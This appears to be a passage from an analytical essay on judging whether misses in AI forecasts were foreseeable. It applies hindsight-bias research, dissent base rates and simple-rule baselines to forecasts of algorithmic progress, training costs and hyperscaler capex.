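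This allowance applies to the separate inputs, not to a range for their product or for the final date. Anyone who gives a 90 percent range for effective compute has already made a claim about how the inputs move together. If that range is too narrow because the simulation assumed independence, the forecaster made a mistake that the correlation doesn't excuse. Successes need the same discount as misses. Three input ranges that all hold during one boom, with a correlation of 0.5, provide about as much evidence of the forecaster's typical bias as one and a half independent results.

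## How to judge whether a miss was foreseeable

A real miss may still have been unavoidable with the information available at the time. To judge whether it was, a reviewer has to reconstruct what a careful forecaster could have known, which is harder after learning the outcome. It helps to choose a method before looking at particular inputs, because otherwise it is easy to pick the standard that gives the expected answer.

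### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975. Students read 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence reporting what had happened. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false.

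In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made, the report raised the probability that students gave to the reported outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one test, the probability of a British victory rose from 34 to 57 percent. Students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who read of a British victory gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from early defeats.

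Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known it, the rise was 8.7 points. This last task is the closest to judging an old AI forecast.

On average, being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, with a range of 1.2-fold to 3.5-fold. If the same holds for AI forecasts, a reader who now thinks an outcome deserved a 10 percent chance would have given it about 5 percent beforehand, or anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The correction may be larger for a surprising outcome, because the effect was strongest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

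Later research supports the existence of the bias but leaves its size uncertain. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies, with smaller effects for real events than for trivia questions. Direct replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. Halving the odds is therefore a rough correction, but it is better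 than none.

### Remedies

The best-known remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, found that this reduced the bias about the results of scientific studies. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also titled *Hindsight Bias*, describe an experiment in which physicians learned a patient's actual diagnosis and then gave a reason why each candidate diagnosis might have been true. This reduced their bias but didn't eliminate it. Roese and Vohs recommend considering only two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable.

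Roese and Vohs call this remedy consistently effective, but the evidence for remedies in general is weaker. Guilbault and colleagues found no less bias in studies that tried to reduce it, by any method, than in other studies. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. The 1991 analysis found less bias among people familiar with the subject, but the 2004 analysis found no relationship.

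*I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias in written accounts, found that reading a distorted account can increase the reader's own bias. So it makes sense for a judge to read the forecaster's original reasoning before any article about why the forecast failed.

Revising an estimate after an outcome is sometimes just learning. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the chance of blue is 50 percent. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate for the sixth should rise, to 57 percent if every mix was equally likely at the start. But someone who said 50 percent before the fifth draw made no mistake. In the same way, a jump in AI spending should change the next forecast, but it doesn't by itself show that the last one was careless.

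### Facts, mechanisms and sizes

Someone judging a miss should ask separately whether the relevant fact was available, whether anyone had named the mechanism, and whether anyone had estimated its probability and size. A fact counts as available if ordinary effort would have found it, even if the forecaster didn't look. In 2022, for instance, chip prices were public but the cost of GPT-4 was not.

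Naming a mechanism takes more than knowing facts, but it isn't enough to set the top of a forecast's range. For example, someone might have written that a popular AI product would set off a race to buy chips. That shows the direction in which a spending forecast could be wrong. To set the top of the range, the forecaster needs a probability for a specific amount of growth, such as a 10 percent chance that spending will triple every year.

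People can sometimes foresee the kind of miss but not its size. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them with some background in AI, who forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated the end-of-2024 total at about $6.4 billion.

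Many of the respondents seem to have extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year. Even tripling the corrected starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. These respondents knew revenue was growing very fast, but they couldn't have predicted the size of the increase from the trend they used.

### What one miss proves

A single outcome outside a 90 percent range is some evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't prove the range was wrong. Suppose a forecaster is either well calibrated and misses one time in ten, or overconfident and misses half the time. A miss is five times as likely from the overconfident forecaster. If we initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the forecaster is overconfident, one miss raises it to 56 percent, and a second, independent miss raises it to 86 percent.

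The distance between the outcome and the range also matters. Suppose a forecaster's 90 percent range runs from half the middle value to twice that value, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster should expect a result above the top of the range once in 20 forecasts, but a result at least four times the middle value only about once in 2,000. One miss that large is strong evidence against the bell curve. It is weaker evidence against a forecaster who gave only the two end points, because that forecaster didn't specify how the other 10 percent was spread.

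A miss can be foreseeable even if the forecaster didn't expect the outcome. A 90 percent range should leave about a 5 percent chance of a value above its top. If the evidence at the time supported more than a 5 percent chance of a value at least as high as the outcome, the range should have included the outcome.

### The use and limits of dissent

Contemporaneous dissent is disagreement with a forecast that someone put on record before the outcome was known. It shows that someone could reach a different view with the information available at the time, so it is good evidence against the claim that nobody could have imagined the outcome. It is much weaker evidence that the outcome was likely.

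With enough dissenters, some will be right by luck. If 40 people each publish an unusual prediction with a 5 percent chance of coming true, and the predictions are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds. One correct dissenter is therefore almost no evidence that the miss was foreseeable. Several correct predictions from one person are better evidence. If all 40 people make five such predictions each, there is less than a 5 percent chance that anyone gets three right by luck. Predictions that all depend on the same AI boom should count for less, because they can easily come true together.

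A famous success can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang reach this conclusion in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal. One analyst in the Journal data correctly called six unusual events, more than anyone else. Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* reports that this analyst was also the least accurate overall, with an average error of 41.5 percent compared with 17.4 percent for the others.

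Suppose a boom occurs in two years out of 20. A forecaster who predicts a boom at random half the time will, on average, call one of the two booms but be right in only ten years. A forecaster who never predicts a boom will miss both booms but be right in 18 years.

Economists had to sort out similar claims after the 2008 financial crisis. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer 2009) credits twelve people with foreseeing it. Each had to have made a public prediction with some timing, explained their reasoning, and linked trouble in the housing market to a wider recession. These criteria are sensible, but they don't count the people whose equally confident predictions failed. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics predicted the wrong crisis* describes a large group of influential economists who, before 2008, predicted a different crisis that never came. Someone deciding in 2006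 which warning to believe would have faced warnings from both groups.

A dissent should count only if it has a date, because even honest people can misremember what they predicted. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

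The judge should also look for dissenters who predicted too little or too much progress. In AI, these include people who thought language models were close to their limits and people such as Sutskever, who in 2017 expected AI to solve robotics within three years. If unusually high forecasts failed about as often as unusually low ones, a few accurate high forecasts don't show that the evidence favored high forecasts.

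A forecast's reasons need checking along with its result. Suppose someone predicted $500 million training runs because chip prices would soar, but the cost reached $500 million because developers bought far more chips at lower prices. That forecast predicted the right amount for the wrong reason, so it wouldn't show that anyone could have foreseen the actual cause.

### The simple-rule test

Another way to judge a forecast is to compare it with a rule that takes no insight. The two usual ones are

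no change: forecast = latest value

trend: forecast = latest value × (past yearly multiple)^years ahead

If either rule would have put the outcome inside a reasonable range, the forecaster could have avoided the miss without any theory of AI. If both rules would have missed, the forecaster needed a reason to expect a break from the past, and whether the miss was foreseeable depends on whether anyone had such a reason.

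The rules must use only data that was available at the time. For the largest training run of 2024, that excludes GPT-4's real cost, which OpenAI kept secret. Some XPT superforecasters took $10 million as the current cost, and a forecast of no change from that figure would have done worse than their median. The trend rule also depends on the starting year, as METR's time horizons show. Picking the starting year that worked best uses hindsight, so it is fairer to try every starting year that a forecaster could have defended.

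On the 38 XPT questions scored so far, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual superforecasters and experts beat neither the trend rule nor the no-change rule. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend rule.

That average may not hold for AI questions, because many of the 38 concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, on which both rules do well. The cost of frontier training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a no-change forecast is too low by a factor of almost six after two years.

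Extrapolation has a mixed record on AI. In the survey that Epoch AI describes, the median forecast was that scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, would rise from 35 to 62 percent. They rose to 82 percent, and Epoch AI thinks respondents missed partly because they hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. But extrapolating revenue also gave too low a figure. Metaculus found that its combined forecasts on AI questions clearly beat naive baselines. This doesn't contradict the XPT result, since combined forecasts are usually better than individual ones and a naive baseline can be easier to beat than a trend line. It is safest to run the test separately for each input.

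### A checklist and three verdicts

1. Check that the miss is real under every definition the forecaster's wording allows.
2. List the facts that ordinary effort would have found by the date of the forecast, using documents written before the outcome.
3. Write down two or three ways the input could have stayed inside the range, with a reason for each.
4. Apply the no-change and trend rules to the data available on that date, with every defensible starting year.
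5. Search for dated statements that named the mechanism, including those that turned out wrong, and check their reasons.
6. Estimate how much probability the evidence supported for a value at least as extreme as the outcome, then halve the odds to allow for hindsight.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The evidence supported more than a 5 percent chance of a value that extreme or, if the forecaster gave only a point estimate, a clearly better estimate |
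| Foreseeable in kind only | The evidence gave good reason to expect an error in this direction, but not one of this size |
| Structural surprise | Both simple rules missed too, and nobody had given a sound reason to expect the change |

Whether a miss was foreseeable has to be judged separately for each forecast, as of the date it was made. Even if a change surprised everyone in its first year, anyone forecasting in the second year could have known about it.

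The survey's revenue miss counts as foreseeable in kind only. Respondents had good reason to expect very fast growth, but even tripling the corrected starting figure would have left them about $11 billion short. A dated forecast of around $30 billion, with sound reasons and a stated probability, could change that judgment.

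## Which misses were foreseeable

The XPT participants had enough information in 2022 to avoid their errors on training costs and chip prices. Cotra could also have allowed for much faster algorithmic progress, since the paper she relied on recorded faster progress. The size and timing of the investment boom were hard to foresee in 2022, but analysts who underestimated it in 2025 had already seen a full year of it.

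### Algorithmic progress

A reader in 2020 who used Cotra's warnings to decide which input to check would have started with hardware prices, but growth in price-performance accounted for only about 5 percent of her error. Hadshar quotes her calling her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", since she had read none of the semiconductor industry's technical reports and interviewed no hardware experts. She gave a weaker warning about algorithmic progress, the input that failed. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she said that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model, and that she hadn't searched the literature systematically.

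The records are better evidence. Hernandez and Brown had found gains of 1.7-fold a year in image recognition and about 3.9-fold in translation. They also cited commercial software from outside machine learning, whose time to solve a standard set of optimization problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a gain of 1.9-fold a year. The later estimate of threefold progress a year lies between the slowest and fastest of these rates.

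Weighting the three records equally gives a one-in-three chance of a rate of threefold or more. Cotra's argument that general abilities improve more slowly than narrow ones is a reason to lower that chance, perhaps to 15 percent. Halving the odds to allow for hindsight leaves 8 percent. The 15 percent is only a judgment, but both figures are above the 5 percent threshold, so a carefully set range would have included threefold progress. Cotra could also have made a better point estimate by keeping the 16-month halving time unchanged.

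If Ho and colleagues are right that the rate is sixfold, Cotra could have foreseen that her figure might be too low, but hardly by how much. In 2020, only the very short Go and Dota 2 records showed a rate that high.

Davidson's 1.3-fold rate is harder to excuse because he published in 2023. By December 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu had found that effective compute for image recognition was doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* had pointed Cotra to the faster rates in Hernandez and Brown's paper and said they had heard that newer data showed efficiency doubling every year.

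Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous AI blogger, noticed the weakness in the algorithmic forecast but not the direction of the error. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nostalgebraist mainly objected that Cotra's conclusion depended on Moore's law continuing. Almost as an aside, Nostalgebraist added that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". This criticism was a good reason to widen the range in both directions, but not to expect faster progress.

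In a February 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replaced Cotra's algorithmic rate with a halving time of 1.5 years, close to Hernandez and Brown's result. He also assumed slower hardware progress, slower economic growth and a maximum training budget one-tenth as large, and he reweighted the hypotheses about the compute requirement. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes didn't do much. In the rough calculation that gives 2052 with all of Cotra's growth rates, the faster algorithmic rate alone would have moved the date about six years earlier. His other changes masked this effect, and he might have seen how much the algorithmic rate mattered if he had changed one setting at a time.

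### Critics who expected earlier dates

The most specific criticism of Cotra's inputs came on 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Hobbhahn (2022) changed her settings and published the results in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. The table converts his doubling times into yearly multiples.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Later estimate |
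|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.7–2.0 | 3 |
| Price-performance | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | not yet known |

His best guess for algorithmic progress was only about a quarter of the way from Cotra's rate to the threefold estimate on a logarithmic scale. Even his aggressive rate was slower than the nine-month doubling that Erdil and Besiroglu published a month later, although he had thanked both for feedback.

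His growth rates account for only roughly six of the sixteen years by which his date changed, since the rough calculation gives about 2046 when it combines them with Cotra's compute requirement. The rest came from two changes that nobody can score yet. He assumed that an AI system would need about 30 times less computation than Cotra thought to match a brain, and he gave much less weight to her hypotheses based on evolution and the genome.

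Hobbhahn also wrote that the halving times should be distributions that change over time, not fixed numbers. Following this advice required no new data and would have helped whether the estimates were too high or too low. He says he collected his disagreements before he knew which way they would move the date, so he is less likely to have chosen inputs to suit a conclusion. In December 2023 he added that he expected AI even sooner than in his aggressive case.

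Yudkowsky argued in December 2021 that Cotra's whole method gave dates too late. He distrusted estimates based on biology, and he expected researchers to find a new paradigm before the 2050s that wouldn't fit into a steady rate of algorithmic progress. He was right to expect faster progress, but so far it has come mostly from the existing paradigm rather than the new one he stressed. Astral Codex Ten is more generous, on the grounds that his argument required only that deep learning pay off quickly or that something else replace it.

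He also gave few numbers. The clearest was an offer of even odds on 2030 to the economist Bryan Caplan, which Astral Codex Ten describes as not totally serious. Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, so Yudkowsky's offer gave arrival by 2030 at least five times the probability she did. Her forecast will have been closer if it arrives in the 2040s.

Kokotajlo also reached an early date. He recalls adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030, and he has said that changing the compute requirement alone is enough to get that date. Someone can agree with Cotra about every growth rate and still expect AI twenty years sooner, so an early date alone is no evidence that the forecaster foresaw faster algorithmic progress or higher spending.

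### The largest training run

People who expected much larger training budgets had published their reasons well before the XPT. In mid-2021, *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (Dewey, 2021) put the budgets of large future runs at $1 billion to $100 billion. Dewey based the lower figure on other expensive science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, which costs about $1 billion a year to run. He based the upper figure on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which would have cost roughly $60 billion and $140 billion a year if scaled to the 2020 economy.

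Dewey was right that AI could become a science of costly experiments, but his timeline of 20 to 50 years was far too slow. GPT-3 cost about $5 million. Going from there to $1 billion in 20 years requires growth of 30 percent a year, and going to $100 billion requires 64 percent. The cost of frontier runs has grown about 140 percent a year. Dewey relied heavily on Cotra's data, so their estimates are not independent.

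Some XPT participants reasoned in the same way. One team cited "strong competition between players with deep pockets" in a rationale that Hadshar quotes. Some members of another team, whose median for 2024 was only $25 million, expected more spending as AI created more value. The participants had named the main mechanism, and at least one team knew that the higher forecasts followed Cotra. Yet the top of the superforecasters' range for 2024 was $70 million, less than a quarter of her conservative figure of $300 million for 2025.

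This miss was foreseeable, because a rough calculation from 2022 data gives a much higher range without requiring knowledge of what GPT-4 had cost. Cotra's guess about unreleased models implied that one of them already held the cost record in October 2022, at $20 million to $80 million. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had found that compute for notable training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Price-performance was improving about 1.3-fold a year, so costs were growing about threefold. At that rate, the record would reach $220 million to $870 million by the end of 2024. At the 63 percent annual growth that Epoch AI later used for the very largest runs, it would reach $58 million to $230 million. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million at rental prices.

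Epoch AI's first range for growth in training spending, released in May 2023, can't show what the tournament's participants should have known, because it used research that came out after the tournament closed. The range was 34 to 91 percent a year with 80 percent confidence, while the superforecasters' answers imply 6.4 to 11 percent through 2050, according to Hadshar. Putting the superforecasters' inputs into Epoch AI's model moved its median date from 2036 to 2065, and spending growth contributed more to that shift than any other input.

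From GPT-4 to Grok 4, costs grew by about 90 to 140 percent a year, depending on the costing method. The low end is just inside Epoch AI's first range, and the high end is just below the range of 146 to 246 percent that replaced it in October 2023. Most of the plausible growth rates fall between the two ranges, so neither looks especially accurate, but the estimates are too rough to call either one a clear miss.

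Other informed people had argued that spending would have to slow. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, argued that the trend OpenAI described in 2018 could last only a few more years, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, made a similar case in 2022. Both were right that such a steep trend couldn't last, but an XPT team that cited AI Impacts mistakenly inferred that costs had flattened.

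In his February 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called a $1 billion training run by 2025 "kind of absurd", since OpenAI had started with a $1 billion pledge. Cotra herself wrote that August that a market downturn had made such a run "a little less likely". Both may have been right to doubt the forecast, because the largest run with a public estimate, Grok 4, cost an estimated $500 million or so. But the downturn didn't hold spending back as Cotra thought it might.

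### Who foresaw the gains from scale

Gwern had published the case for scaling in 2020, and by 2021 some people had acted on it, including OpenAI, which went on to train GPT-4. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, is more useful for judging foresight because it gives a sequence of dated predictions. It predicted the rise of chatbots, $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps.

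Several correct predictions in one document are much better evidence than one correct number, which could be luck. The export controls also depended on governments, so they weren't just another consequence of the AI boom. But admirers chose these four predictions after the fact, and a fair score would also count everything the essay got wrong. Still, the prediction about training costs alone weakens the claim that nobody in 2022 could have imagined a training run costing more than $70 million.

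None of this would have led a forecaster to predict 50 percent on MATH for June 2022. Even Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the contestants did. GPT-3's sudden success at arithmetic was a reason to allow for a large jump, but the result also depended on training methods that Google hadn't yet published. The contestants could have foreseen that their forecasts might be too low, but not that they would be this far off.

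### The investment boom

The strongest evidence that the boom was a surprise comes from people who already believed in scaling. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that she was somewhat surprised not to have seen more vigorous commercialization of language models. She took this as some evidence that the models were less impressive than she had thought, or that it was hard to make money from them. ChatGPT came out that November. One commenter had a better explanation, that large companies feared being embarrassed if their models said something harmful. But even that commenter expected the problem to slow releases.

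Both simple rules also fail for a forecast made in 2022. Assuming no change gives $159 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2026, and extending the growth since 2020 gives $427 billion. The actual figure was $777 billion, which required average growth of 49 percent a year for four years. The highest growth in any recent year had been 35 percent.

For 2022, "structural surprise" is the fairest description of the size and timing of the capex acceleration, even though a few people had identified part of the explanation. XPT participants had named competition between rich companies, but those companies had been competing for years while their capex grew at the old rate, so competition alone was no reason to expect an acceleration. Kokotajlo had predicted popular chatbots, which were a better reason to expect one but gave no indication of whether capex would double or quintuple.

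Analysts had more evidence by the start of 2024, because AI chip sales had surged the year before. On average, they later raised their estimates by 33 percent. Adding that to their forecast for 2024 gives $246 billion, close to the actual $241 billion. But the average covers a decade that includes the boom, so using it for 2024 is partly hindsight. Analysts had reason to expect their forecast to be too low, but not yet by that much.

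Some of the best-known warnings that year went the other way. Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, expected companies to spend over $1 trillion on AI infrastructure over the next several years. He asked what $1 trillion problem AI would solve (quoted in Willison, 2024). Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI too much spend too little benefit*, which included his views, noted that the spending had produced little so far.

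Covello predicted that the hyperscalers would rein in their spending if their shares did badly for long enough (Lichtenberg, 2026, *At some point you've got to make money*). The shares did underperform, but the companies spent more. Their capex from 2024 to 2026 came to about $1.4 trillion, so even the total that alarmed him may have been too low, though not all of that money went to AI. Covello now blames a fear of missing out at every level of the supply chain, and concedes that consumers adopted AI far faster than he expected. He still thinks companies have moved further from earning a return. He could be right about that, because his mistake was to assume that poor returns would stop the spending.

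In April 2025, *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* (Jander, 2025) used a more mechanical argument to predict a fall of 20 to 30 percent. Capex at five large cloud companies was about to pass 22 percent of revenue, compared with 11 to 16 percent in the previous four years. A return to 16 percent of the same revenue would be a 27 percent fall. A fall of 20 to 30 percent from Vanguard's 2025 total, which covers a slightly different group of companies, gives $291 billion to $333 billion for 2026, less than half the outcome.

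The misses for 2025 and 2026 were foreseeable. This forecast returns to an average that no longer applied, as the forecasts in Hendry's hedgehog graphs do. The analysts' consensus at the start of 2025, about $314 billion for 2026, was no better. Capex had just grown 56 percent in a year, and two more years of that growth would have brought it to about $590 billion. Analysts had good reasons to expect an eventual slowdown, but those reasons didn't justify putting the chance that the latest trend would continue or speed up below 5 percent.

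### How much credit the dissenters deserve

The failed warnings show that informed people disagreed and the answer wasn't obvious, so the people who were right about training costs deserve more credit. Picking the most dramatic forecast wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI's 2018 trend was about 500 times too high for 2024. Cotra's own short-term forecasts were also too high. Hadshar quotes her as thinking it quite likely that someone would finish an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-4 cost $40–78 million in 2022.

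The same disagreement makes choosing the wrong side more forgivable, since a superforecaster in 2022 had no sure way to tell that Cotra would be closer than the teams who thought costs had flattened. But a 90 percent range can include both views, and usually should when informed people disagree by a factor of ten. The superforecasters' range left out Cotra's view.

The forecasters' individual records are mixed. Cotra was right about scaling and nearly right about the largest training run, but badly wrong about algorithms. Nostalgebraist spotted the weak input in Bio Anchors, but also wrote *larger language models may disappoint you*. Hobbhahn moved nearly every important setting in what now looks like the right direction, but didn't move the most important one far enough. Kokotajlo has the best claim to foresight because he made specific predictions about several things, though his early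 date for transformative AI shouldn't count in his favor yet.

Dissent about capex deserves less weight, whether it predicted a slowdown or rapid growth. Most of the prominent warnings after 2023 predicted a slowdown, and a forecaster could have beaten them by assuming that growth would match the previous year's. Predicting rapid growth in 2025 therefore took little insight. If capex growth falls sharply in 2027, people who have predicted a slowdown every year since 2024 will deserve little credit for being right.

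### Verdicts

Whether two of the misses were foreseeable depends on how strictly one judges the modeler. The miss in Cotra's starting price for compute counts as foreseeable because she knew about the better chip and could have asked what large companies paid. She couldn't have known, though, that developers would later use their chips more efficiently.

Anyone who wrote out the formula for physical compute could have seen that run length had been left out, but not how fast runs would lengthen. None of the critics above mentioned the omission. One XPT team discussed run length, but only as a limit on spending, because developers seemed to agree that runs of more than a few months were unwise.

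| Input and forecast | Main cause of the miss | What was knowable, and when | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, Cotra, 2020 | narrow record, then adjusted to be slower | faster records in the same paper, 2020 | foreseeable if the true rate is threefold; in kind only if it is sixfold |
| Algorithmic progress, Davidson, 2023 | same slow rate as Bio Anchors | nine-month doubling, December 2022 | foreseeable |
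| Run length, Cotra and Davidson | no setting for it in the models | the missing factor, 2020, but not its growth rate | foreseeable in kind only |
| Starting price of compute, Cotra, 2020 | older chip and wrong buyer's price | the newer chip's advantage, 2020 | foreseeable |
| Price of compute in 2024, XPT | out-of-date source | current retail prices, 2022 | foreseeable |
| Largest run by end of 2024, XPT | out-of-date starting cost, made worse by low expected growth | Cotra's figures, compute trends and Microsoft's investment, all by October 2022 | foreseeable |
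| MATH and MMLU scores for June 2022 | low expectations of scale, plus new methods | sudden gains in GPT-3, 2020 | foreseeable in kind only |
| Capex in 2026, extrapolated from 2022 | regime change | competition, but no evidence of an acceleration | structural surprise |
| Capex in 2024, analysts at the start of that year | regime change | surge in AI chip sales, 2023 | foreseeable in kind only |
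| Capex in 2025 and 2026, analysts at the start of 2025 | return to the old growth rate | 56 percent growth in 2024 | foreseeable |
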